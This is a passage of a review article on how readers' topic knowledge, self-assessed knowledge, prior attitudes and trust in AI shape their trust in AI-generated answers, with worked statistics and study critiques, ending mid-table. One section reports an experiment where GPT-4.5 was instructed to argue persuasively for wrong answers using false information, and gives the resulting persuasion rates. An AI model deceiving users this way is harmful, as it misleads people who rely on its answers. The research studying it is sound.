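# How prior knowledge and prior attitudes affect trust in AI-generated information

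## Trust, acceptance and influence, and what a moderator is

People now get much of their information from text written by AI systems, such as chatbot answers, summaries at the top of search results, and leaflets drafted by a language model (a program that learns from a large body of writing to produce new text). In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran more than 11,000 search queries through Google across seven countries, and 51% of the health queries and 56% of the general-knowledge queries returned an AI-written answer. Such text is often right but sometimes wrong, and most readers cannot check it on the spot. How they respond depends partly on the text and partly on their prior knowledge and attitudes. A nurse and an accountant may read the same answer about vaccines differently, and so may a supporter and an opponent of vaccination. Psychologists, computer scientists and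 political scientists study these differences, drawing on older work about how people take advice from one another and from machines.

Studies of trust in AI-generated information measure different responses. Some measure how much readers say they trust a text, some measure whether readers follow its advice, and some measure whether readers change their minds. Readers often show one of these responses without the others.

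### Three responses to a text

Trust is the attitude that a source will be right or helpful when one cannot be sure that it is. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar, common definition that includes uncertainty and vulnerability. Somebody who can verify an answer without effort has no need to trust it. Acceptance is adopting or acting on what a source says, however much one claims to trust it. Influence is the change that a text causes in a person's belief or attitude. Measuring it requires a comparison with either the same person's earlier answer or the answers of similar people who did not read the text.

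Suppose a woman opposes a nuclear power station planned near her town, and rates her support for it at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. She asks a chatbot about the risks and reads that coal causes far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. She thinks chatbots make things up, and she rates her trust in the answer at 2 out of 7. But the comparison with coal makes sense to her, she repeats it to a neighbour that evening, and her support rises to 40. Her trust is low, yet she has accepted one of the answer's claims and the answer has influenced her, though perhaps by less than ten points. If similar people who read about something else moved from 30 to 32 in the same period, the influence is about eight points.

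Experiments have found many readers like her. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, rate their belief from 0 to 100, and discuss it with an AI model that offered counterevidence. In the second of their two studies, average belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked with the AI about an unrelated subject. Participants had rated beforehand how much they agreed with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". Costello and colleagues then pooled that study with two earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 people. Among people one standard deviation below average in trust, about the cutoff for the most distrustful sixth, the conversation still lowered belief by an estimated 10.7 points.

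Trust can also be high without any visible influence. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy than the human one, by 0.92 standard deviations. Their average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, but these differences could be due to chance. One likely reason is that the two kinds of adviser suggested nearly the same amount when they named one (£36.70 and £35.90 on average), so trusting the AI more would have made little difference to the donation.

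People can accept AI-generated information because it is convenient. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI's competence, including in mathematics, but relied on it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

### How researchers measure each

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. Li and Aral asked readers how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and combined the answers into one score. Other instruments include the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form of it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of trust measures, reports that scores on both change when experimenters vary how trustworthy a system is, but warns that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgment. The timing of the question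 also affects what is measured. Costello and colleagues measured a characteristic of the person by asking about AI in general before the conversation. Li and Aral asked about a particular text after people had read it, so their scores measure a response to that text.

Researchers usually measure acceptance by whether a person follows or rejects the AI's answer. Counting agreement alone is misleading, because a person who already held the AI's answer will agree with it without relying on it. Most experimenters therefore collect the person's own answer before showing the AI's, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and argue that trust ratings are a poor guide to reliance.

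Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used the behavioural measure in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on topics such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered those five again. When participants weren't told the correct answers, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

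Measuring influence on opinions requires attitude scores from before and after reading, preferably with a control group. Even then, the result depends on how researchers score the change. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used three measures: whether people switched sides, how far they moved along a scale, and how much they thought the AI had influenced them. Very assertive answers shifted beliefs along the scale, but moderately confident answers were the only ones that raised the rate of switching sides.

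Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure the response by degrees. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, sees an AI's estimate of 140, and settles on 110. The weight is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 10/40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they chose the midpoint between the two estimates, and 1 means they adopted the AI's estimate.

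The ratio is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and small changes can distort it when the two are close. If the first guess was 138, a final answer of 139 gives a weight of 0.5, even though the person moved by only one sweet. The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the original example, a person who ends up at 150, beyond the advice, scores 1.25, and one who retreats to 90 scores −0.25. For one summary, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) dropped rounds in which the advice and first estimate were less than five units apart, then set any remaining ratio below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This steadies the average but hides anyone who moved away from the advice, a reaction that matters when studying people who dislike AI.

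Most of the evidence on typical weights concerns advice in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, they moved 32% of the way from their own estimate to the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Whether a weight of 0.25 or 0.37 is too low depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person being advised. Psychologists call it egocentric discounting when people give advice less weight than its accuracy deserves.

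### What a moderator is

Topic knowledge might change how readers respond to an AI text, and so might a strong opinion. The technical word for such a characteristic is moderator. Baron and Kenny, in the 1986 article from which much of psychology took the term, define it as a variable that affects the direction or strength of the relation between two others. The standard way to write this down is an equation with a product in it:

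Y = b0 + b1X + b2M + b3XM

Suppose Y is a reader's attitude after reading, on a 0–100 scale. X is 1 if the reader got an AI text on the issue and 0 if the reader got a control text on something else. M is 1 for readers with high topic knowledge and 0 for readers with low topic knowledge. The following averages are invented.

| | Control text | AI text | Effect of the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low topic knowledge | 50 | 60 | +10 |
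| High topic knowledge | 55 | 59 | +4 |

Here b0 is 50, the score of low-knowledge readers who saw the control text. b1 is 10, the effect of the AI text on low-knowledge readers, and b2 is 5, the gap between the two groups without the AI text. The effect of the AI text on high-knowledge readers is b1 + b3. That effect is 4, so b3, which measures the moderation, is −6. If b3 were −13, the AI text would have lowered high-knowledge readers' scores by 3 points, so the effect would have differed in direction as well as strength.

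The coefficient for moderation is b3, not b2. A survey may find that knowledgeable people are more favourable to a policy, or that they rate AI text lower across the board, but neither finding shows that knowledge changes how an AI text affects them. With this coding, b1 is the effect in the low-knowledge group, not the average effect, which is 7 if the groups are equally large. When M is a scale instead of two groups, b3 is the change in the effect per point. In the pooled data of Costello and colleagues, each additional point of trust in AI on the seven-point scale went with a further 2.13-point drop in conspiracy belief.

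### Two comparisons that studies run together

The meaning of a moderator depends on what X stands for. In the example, X compares an AI text with a control text, so b3 measures how much knowledge changes the effect of the AI text. In many other experiments, everyone reads the same text, but half the readers are told that an AI wrote it and half that a person did. In those experiments, b3 measures how much knowledge changes readers' reaction to AI as a source.

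Prior knowledge can change how an AI label affects trust without changing how much a text persuades, and the reverse is also possible. Experts might trust a text much less when it is labeled as AI-generated, while novices ignore the label, yet both groups might shift their opinions equally after reading it. Or the label might make no difference to anybody, while experts are persuaded less than novices by any author because they know the counterarguments. Li and Aral tested the effect of a label on trust by showing 4,927 American participants identical information presented as AI search or as traditional search. On average, participants trusted it less as AI search, and the gap varied with education, work in technology and experience with AI. That result does not show whether graduates are easier for an AI to persuade, and an effect on trust need not carry over to influence. Gallegos and colleagues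 (2025) found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effects.

### Why moderators are hard to establish

Experimenters can randomly assign who reads the AI text, but not who knows a lot about nuclear power or who opposes it. Such prior knowledge and attitudes tend to be correlated with other traits. The high-knowledge readers in the table, for example, may also be older, better educated and more used to chatbots, and any of these could be the reason the text influences them less. Kenny (2018) calls a variable that is only correlated with the real cause a "proxy" moderator, and points out that researchers can't distinguish it from a "true" moderator without manipulating the variable.

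Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, distinguishes the claim that an effect differs between groups from the claim that changing the moderator would change the effect. A well-run experiment can establish the first, but the second is much harder to establish. Knowing that the effect differs between groups may be enough to decide whom to warn about a misleading chatbot. Showing that teaching people about a topic would protect them requires evidence that changing their knowledge would change the effect.

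Adding education to the equation as an ordinary control adjusts the average level of Y but does not show whether education changes the effect of the text. Bansak proposes estimating how knowledge relates to the outcome among readers of the AI text, adjusting for background differences, then doing the same among readers of the control text and subtracting one estimate from the other. The result shows how knowledge itself changes the text's effect only if the researcher has measured every background difference that matters, which is difficult. A cleaner design is to assign knowledge, for example by teaching a random half of the readers about the topic beforehand, though attitudes are harder to assign.

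The timing of measurement and the limits of a scale can also produce misleading evidence of moderation. Kenny advises measuring the moderator before the treatment. In one analysis, Costello and colleagues had to use a measure of open-mindedness taken about 12 days after the conversation, and they acknowledge that participants persuaded by the AI might have described themselves as more open-minded as a result. A ceiling on the scale can also look like moderation. If knowledgeable readers already score 95 out of 100, their score cannot rise by ten points, however much they trust the text.

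Detecting an interaction can take a much larger sample than detecting an average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) considers N people divided evenly into four cells. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the average treatment effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction, which is a difference between two differences. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to have the same power, which is the chance of getting a statistically significant result when the effect is real. A study with 80% power for its average effect has about 10% power for such an interaction, and the estimates that reach significance overstate the true value more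 than threefold on average.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction, and Gelman acknowledges that larger interactions require smaller samples. In the invented example, the average effect is 7 points and the interaction is 6. With a standard deviation of 25 points, 400 readers give 80% power to detect the average effect. Detecting the interaction with the same power requires about 2,200 readers, and with 400 the power is about 22%.

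A researcher with those 400 readers could also conclude, without enough evidence, that knowledge protects people. If the estimates matched the true values exactly, the AI text would have a clearly significant effect on low-knowledge readers (10 points, standard error 3.5) and no significant effect on high-knowledge readers (4 points, same standard error). But the difference between the groups would be 6 points with a standard error of 5, which chance could well produce. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this inference among the reasons so many underpowered interaction studies seem to have worked, along with splitting the sample at the median of one variable after another until an effect appears.

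Real moderators are often smaller than the invented one. Kenny cites a review of 30 years of research in which the average moderator explained less than 1% of the variance left unexplained by the other terms. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, note that researchers often plan a study around its main effect and then report smaller effects from the same data, so one should expect those comparisons to be underpowered, "potentially severely". A significant moderator in a single study, even one with several hundred people, is therefore weak evidence. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, the AI conversation worked better on women than on men by 8.3 points (p = .003) in the second study of Costello and colleagues, but their first study and the two earlier experiments showed no such difference.

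### Four things a reader brings

"Prior knowledge and attitudes" covers at least four states, and experiments on one of them are poor evidence about the others. Topic knowledge is what a person knows about the subject of a text, as shown by a test or training. Felt knowledge is how much they believe they know, which researchers measure by asking about familiarity or confidence. Prior attitude is the view a person holds for or against something before reading. General trust in AI is their overall attitude toward AI as a source before reading the text.

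The woman who opposes the power station might score poorly on a physics test, feel well informed after months of local meetings, hold a firm view and have a low opinion of chatbots. An engineer at the plant might know a great deal, favour the project and use a chatbot every day. If they respond differently to the same answer, the cause could be any of four factors: actual knowledge, perceived knowledge, attitude to the project or attitude to chatbots. These factors are likely to be correlated across a whole sample, so the proxy problem arises again.

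Measuring felt knowledge and a favourable view of the AI together can show whether they offset each other. In the experiment behind *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people looked at photographs, estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21, and received AI recommendations. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way in which the recommendations relate to the truth.) The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave the AI. Participants who were 50 points more confident in their own prior judgment, on a 100-point scale, gave the AI about 0.14 less weight on average, while those who believed it was 50 points more accurate gave it about 0.17 more. A confident person who also thought the AI accurate could therefore give it about as much weight as an unsure person who did not.

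## Knowing a topic, feeling that one knows it, and catching an AI's mistakes

Some people who feel well informed about a subject would do badly on a test of it, but researchers who study AI-generated text often measure only how informed people feel. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), for example, measures "domain knowledge" by asking participants to rate how well they know financial markets and investments. The paper uses self-ratings because the outcomes it studies, trust and perceived risk, are also perceptions. That is reasonable for its question, but self-ratings cannot show whether people who understand finance are better at noticing bad financial advice.

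How much people feel they know about a topic can differ greatly from how much they actually know. In experiments by Jones and colleagues on assistants that argue for wrong answers, participants were at least 90% confident in about a fifth of their own first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Each question had two options, so random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The researchers deliberately picked hard questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size, and confidence is probably a better guide in everyday matters. Even on these questions, participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered slightly more of the questions in those fields correctly.

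### What knowledge could do

A chatbot asked why summer is warmer than winter might correctly cite the tilt of the Earth's axis, or it might repeat the common mistake that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. A reader who knows that the Earth is closest to the sun in January, during the northern winter, will reject the mistaken answer. If knowledge works by exposing errors like this, it should reduce the influence of wrong text without changing the influence of correct text.

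Knowledge could also make arguments less novel. Someone who learned at school that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons gains nothing from reading it again, and an argument that a person has already weighed is unlikely to change their mind, whether it is right or wrong. Or knowledge could make correct text easier to recognise. A reader who could not have explained the seasons may still remember that Australia has summer in December, see that the tilt accounts for this, and accept the answer with more confidence than a reader who knows nothing about the topic.

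Feeling that one knows a topic does not necessarily do any of these things. Someone who is sure that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons may feel as well informed as an astronomer, and may reject an AI's correct answer because it contradicts that belief.

| What the reader brings | Response to a correct text | Response to a wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that exposes errors | Unchanged | Less influence |
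| Knowledge that makes arguments familiar | Less influence | Less influence |
| Knowledge that confirms correct claims | More acceptance | Unchanged |
| Felt knowledge alone | Less influence if it contradicts the reader | Less influence if it contradicts the reader |

An experiment needs both accurate and inaccurate texts to tell these explanations apart. If every text is accurate, a knowledgeable reader who doesn't change their mind may have heard the arguments before or may be overconfident. If every text is inaccurate, the same reader may have spotted the error or may have heard the arguments before. Few experimenters have used both kinds of text and also tested what their participants knew.

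### Familiarity and AI search summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. For 1,608 participants, the page also had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The other 396 saw no summary. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the headlines and snippets on the page, so the summaries changed the emphasis but added no information.

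Participants then rated the food or practice on three six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial, and the researchers averaged the ratings into an attitude score. Compared with seeing no summary, a summary of benefits raised this score by 0.38 points and a summary of harms lowered it by 0.40. The harm summaries also shifted people's intentions, such as whether they would drink raw milk, and their support for policies by about a third of a point each. The benefit summaries had smaller average effects, of 0.15 points on intentions and 0.06 on policy support, which could be due to chance.

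The benefit summaries had less effect on participants who were more familiar with the topic. Participants rated their familiarity with the topic's effects on health on a six-point scale, and each additional point was associated with a 0.19-point smaller effect on attitudes (p = .003). Two additional points were therefore enough to cancel an average effect. The interaction was about the same for intentions (−0.20, p = .003) and weaker for policy support (−0.09, p = .146).

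The harm summaries showed no such pattern. These summaries lower people's ratings, so the interaction would have been positive if familiar readers had resisted them. None of the three interactions was significant, and the closest, for intentions, was negative (−0.11, p = .103), meaning that familiar readers moved slightly more. The control group might explain this, because the researchers compared both kinds of summary with the same 396 people. If the more familiar people in that group happened to have unusually favourable intentions, both interactions would shift in the negative direction.

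General trust in AI was more consistently related to how much the summaries influenced readers. Each additional point of trust, also on a six-point scale, was associated with a larger effect of benefit summaries on attitudes (0.25, p = .001) and intentions (0.22, p = .007). Trust was also associated with a larger effect of harm summaries on intentions (−0.16, p = .045) and policy support (−0.17, p = .023), though not on attitudes (p = .314). The signs are opposite for benefit and harm summaries, as expected if trusting readers move further toward whatever the summary favours, and a peculiarity of the control group could not easily produce this pattern.

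The results support the narrow claim that people who felt unfamiliar with a health topic responded more to a favourable summary of it. They do not show that familiarity protects people from AI summaries in general. They also do not show that familiarity matters more for good news than for bad, because Xu and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between the two interactions. Xu and colleagues presented the analyses of familiarity and trust as exploratory. They tested twelve interactions with familiarity, including those involving the placement of the summary, and only two were significant.

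Participants also rated their familiarity and their trust in AI after seeing the page, so the summary may have changed the ratings. For example, participants whose minds it changed could easily have concluded that they hadn't known much about raw milk.

Xu and colleagues attribute the familiarity result to novelty, citing older research in which unfamiliar arguments changed more minds. This explanation fits the design poorly because the control group saw the same claims in the search results. Unfamiliar readers may not have known which of twelve conflicting results to believe and so followed the summary, while familiar readers may have had some basis for choosing. Familiar readers may also have noticed errors. Some of the pages contained false claims, but the researchers pooled the four topics in their analysis, so the results do not show whether familiar readers resisted the false summaries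 more than the true ones.

### Specialist topics

*The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (Li, Chen and Demartini, 2026) offers a sharper contrast between people who know a subject and people who don't. The participants were 30 university students, half of them from chemical or environmental engineering. Each considered eight public issues, of which four required some knowledge of chemistry, such as the chemical leaks in Ohio and the long-lasting pollutants known as PFAS, and four did not, such as banning TikTok and legalising LSD. For each issue, students read a short description, gave an opinion, read five more texts by AI or human authors, and said whether they had changed their minds. They then learned the supposed source of each text and could change their minds again.

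Li and colleagues report that students changed their opinions less often on the chemistry topics. Students were also less likely to change their opinions on topics they felt they knew better. Each additional point of familiarity on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of a change by about 0.61, after adjusting for confidence and other variables. In the interviews, most students said they were less likely to change their minds about an issue they had heard of and already had a view on.

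The sample is very small. Thirty students each judged eight topics, giving 240 observations, but only 15 of the students were specialists, and eight answers from the same student are not independent. The researchers also do not list the type of topic among the significant predictors of opinion change. The finding about chemistry topics is therefore only suggestive.

In the interviews, students without a chemistry background found the evidence hard to follow, so they relied on the texts' stated conclusions. When those conclusions conflicted, the students tended to keep their first opinion. The doctoral students in chemistry and related fields paid more attention to the chemical details than to the writer's conclusions. A specialist could therefore keep an opinion after checking the argument, while a non-specialist could keep one because they were unable to check it. This means a low rate of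 opinion change does not by itself show that people used their knowledge to resist a text.

The specialists said that their training let them check facts quickly and made them harder to mislead. Li and colleagues could not test this because they had fact-checked every text before the experiment, leaving no errors to catch.

### Errors in AI answers, and help with noticing them

AI systems can make mistakes even when they are given the right answers. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), 70 students took a mock statistics exam, and a language model that had been given the instructors' solutions wrote feedback on their work. Of 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (7%) contained something wrong or confusing, and the people who most needed to notice these errors were students still learning statistics. Many of the errors were one-word slips or bad translations, but some were misleading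 explanations of statistical concepts. Feedback on 25 of the 38 exam tasks contained at least one error.

Developers can give readers some warning, for example by displaying a chatbot's confidence in its answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and varied whether the answer was correct. Indicators of the chatbot's confidence or its sources had only a small effect on readers' first impressions, and the effect disappeared once readers learned whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues separately surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most verify AI answers at least sometimes, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources.

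Looking things up can partly make up for not knowing a topic, but how much it helps depends on what people consult. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of checking AI-generated answers that contained known errors. People used either the full document, passages that a search tool had picked from it, or an AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer. Those using the passages judged the answers about as well as those using the full document, and faster. The AI explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and became less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

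### Students marking wrong physics answers

An early experiment with physics students is unusual because it compared their responses to wrong and correct answers according to how much they felt they knew. In February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, gave 102 students three questions about mechanics. Each question came with four answers, all attributed to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had written three of them, which were all wrong, incomplete or misleading, and the researchers had written the fourth, which was correct. Before seeing the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would have earned on the question in an exam.

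On the easy question, about rolling motion, and the medium one, about waves, students rated the correct answer clearly higher for scientific accuracy than incorrect ones. This gap was wider among students who expected to do well. Self-assessment accounted for about 14% of the variation in the gap on the easy question and 11% on the medium one, where the relationship was borderline significant (p = .05).

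The relationship disappeared on the hard question, which asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a stirred glass of water. They gather there because a secondary current runs inward along the bottom. One of ChatGPT's answers wrongly attributed the effect to buoyancy. Students rated its language as highly as the correct answer's and its accuracy nearly as highly, although the difference in accuracy ratings was still significant in a follow-up test (p = .01). Students who expected a good mark were no better at telling the answers apart than students who expected a poor one. Few had studied the problem, so their self-assessments could reflect little knowledge of the topic.

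Of the 85 students who gave an opinion, 50 strongly agreed that chatbot answers are not always correct, so a lack of general scepticism does not explain why students missed mistakes. People can know that some answers are wrong without being able to tell which ones. Students seem to have used the writing as a clue, since their ratings of accuracy and of language were correlated at between .45 and .60. But the ratings could also be correlated because a correct explanation reads more clearly to somebody who understands it.

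Two conditions helped the students. Most had seen the easy question and its solution in class a few weeks earlier, so they could remember the answer instead of working out what was wrong with ChatGPT's. They also read four competing answers to each question, which let them see contradictions. Chatbot users normally get one answer, as did the readers in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

### Assistants that are always wrong

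A chatbot can also defend its answer when a reader objects. To test whether people can resist this, Jones and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer and allowed it to use false information. They told participants only that "an advisor" would discuss the questions with them and might not always be correct. On the first four questions, GPT-4.5 argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth and final question, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

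In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the researchers chose a final question on which the participant had been very unsure, and the assistant gave about half of the participants a true answer. In the third, with 420 students, they chose the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a false answer. The table gives the share of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the final question after a conversation.

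| Average confidence in own answer | Feedback after each question | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

Unsure participants were easy to persuade, whether the answer was true or false. In the first experiment, false answers persuaded 82% of them and true answers 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these participants would have switched answers anyway because they had little confidence. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have done so on these questions, well below the observed rates. For the confident participants in the third experiment, the expected rate was only about 3%, so almost all of the switching was due to the assistant.

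Initial confidence reduced persuasion in all four experiments, including the fourth, which compared the AI with human advisers. To examine whether confidence protected people only when they were right, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from the four experiments in which the assistant disagreed with the participant and the truth of its answer did not depend on its record. Among people who had started with the correct answer, the assistant persuaded an estimated 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who had started with the wrong answer, the figures were 83% and 77%, a decline that could be due to chance.

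Confidence mostly helped people who were right, which suggests that some of them had real knowledge with which to test the assistant's arguments. Mere stubbornness should have made people about equally resistant to true and false answers. The assistant's argument also seems to matter. When the assistant only stated its answer, without a conversation, people accepted false answers about as often as true ones. Knowledgeable readers may need to see a false explanation before they can tell what is wrong with a false answer. This pooled analysis was exploratory, though, and an estimated 60% of people who were correct and 90% confident still gave in.

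Participants who considered themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were as easy to persuade as the others (p = .40 across the three fields). Need for cognition, a taste for effortful thinking, helped a little, with a difference of one standard deviation associated with 3.9 percentage points less persuasion. Dahlkemper and colleagues had found that felt knowledge predicted better judgments, but they asked students how well they would do on the specific question whose answers they then judged. Someone who has taken several physics courses may still not understand a problem about billiard balls, so a rating for a whole field is a poor guide to what a person knows about one question. Professional experience may be a better guide. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that experienced tutors followed wrong AI suggestions less often than novices did, though they also rejected some correct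 ones.

When participants received feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded far fewer of them than one that had been right four times. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. Participants without feedback in the third experiment still rejected many individual errors. In the conversations before the final question, they accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own but only 48% of the false ones. Yet they gave the assistant as much credit on the final question as before. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

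Unsure people often followed the assistant even after feedback showed that it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants who had watched it fail four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its next answer. They had little other information to rely on. Anyone who realized that the assistant was always wrong could have picked the opposite answer, but four failures may not have been enough to make participants confident in that pattern.

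These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The assistant had instructions to persuade and always disagreed on the final question, while a chatbot that is wrong by accident may back down when the user objects. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and the researchers excluded those who looked things up. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where the participants did worst, and seldom get prompt, reliable feedback.

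### People who overestimate themselves

Feeling knowledgeable could also make people reject good advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied this in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) through the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their performance. They gave 249 people two batches of six multiple-choice logic problems. Participants answered each problem alone, saw an AI system's answer, which was correct on four problems in each batch, and answered again. After each batch, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The researchers subtracted the actual number from the estimate and sorted participants by the result for the first batch.

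| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Adopted the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |

He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to relying too little on AI. The overestimators did switch to the AI's answer less often, and they missed a lot of good advice. But people who trust their own judgment too much should also keep their correct answers more often when the AI is wrong, and the overestimators did not. On average they did so the least of the three groups, though the difference from the accurate group was not significant.

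The way the researchers measured overestimation may explain both results. Suppose two participants each believe they got four problems right. One followed the AI's good advice and did get four, while the other ignored it and got two. The first counts as accurate and the second as overestimating by two, although both rated their performance equally. Because participants' scores already include the effect of the advice, someone can count as an overestimator just by ignoring good advice or giving up correct answers to follow bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that people who scored low without realising it had used the AI badly, but it cannot show that an inflated self-image was the reason.

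He and colleagues also gave some participants a short tutorial between the two batches, with four practice problems, the correct answers and explanations of any mistakes. Among participants who had misjudged themselves, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. Overestimators' final accuracy rose only from 46% to 51%, which could be chance, while underestimators' final accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suspect that learning how well they had done made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. But with only six problems in a batch, people who score better than they expected have often been lucky, and they will tend to do worse on the next batch with or without a tutorial. A cleaner design would measure people's skill and their estimates of it on separate problems, before they see any advice.

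## Why experts discount automated advice, and when they follow it into error

An experienced engineer should usually give a chatbot's estimate of a bridge's load less weight than a first-year student should, because the engineer's own estimate is better. People who keep their own answer are therefore not always overconfident. Still, many researchers think that experts discount advice too much. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that experts tend to discount even advice that is better than their own judgment, while novices follow poor advice without enough scrutiny. For numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how much weight advice deserves, and so whether people give it too little or too much.

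### Why people favour their own estimates

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people gave an adviser's estimates less weight than their own. They were sensitive to the quality of the advice, but they discounted even good advice. They formed opinions of advisers quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, attributes this egocentric discounting to people having access to their own reasons but not their adviser's. Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser guesses 1830 (it opened in 1869). The person can recall their reasons for choosing 1905 but sees only a number from the adviser. If people weigh opinions by the evidence that comes to mind, they will favour their own. This explanation also implies that people who know more will discount advice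 more, because they have more evidence to recall.

Yaniv asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events from the previous 300 years. They then saw another student's estimate for each event, drawn at random from a pool, and gave a final answer. They earned a bonus for each final answer more accurate than average. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. Students whose first estimates were more accurate than the median gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest.

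In a second study, with 48 students, the more knowledgeable half discounted advice more when it was far from their own estimate, giving near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17. The less knowledgeable half gave near advice a weight of 0.44 and far advice 0.49. Only somebody who knows roughly when the canal opened has grounds for dismissing a date a century away. In a third study, with 76 students, a computer produced advice by adding years to the student's estimate or subtracting them. Students gave more weight to advice that pointed toward the truth than to advice that pointed away from it, so they were partly judging the advice and not just defending their first answer.

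Yaniv considers a rival explanation, that people discount advice to protect their self-image or to stay consistent. The students answered in private, had money at stake and did not have to justify themselves, which counts against it. A bias in one's own favour that was equally strong in everybody also would not explain why the better informed discounted more. This second argument is weaker if people who know more history also take more pride in their answers.

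### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose a person and an AI both estimate some quantity. Neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent. If the person gives the AI's estimate a weight of w, the error of the final estimate is (1 − w) times the person's error plus w times the AI's error. Its expected square is

(1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × AI error variance

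The best weight makes this as small as possible. At that point its slope with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w) × own error variance + 2w × AI error variance = 0

Solving for w gives

w = own error variance / (own error variance + AI error variance)

The variance is the square of the typical error (the standard deviation). If the AI's typical error is 10, a novice with a typical error of 20 should give the AI's estimate a weight of 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. The table shows the best weight for three people and the typical error of their final estimates with that weight and with a weight of 0.4.

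| | Own error | Best weight for the AI | Final error at the best weight | Final error at a weight of 0.4 |
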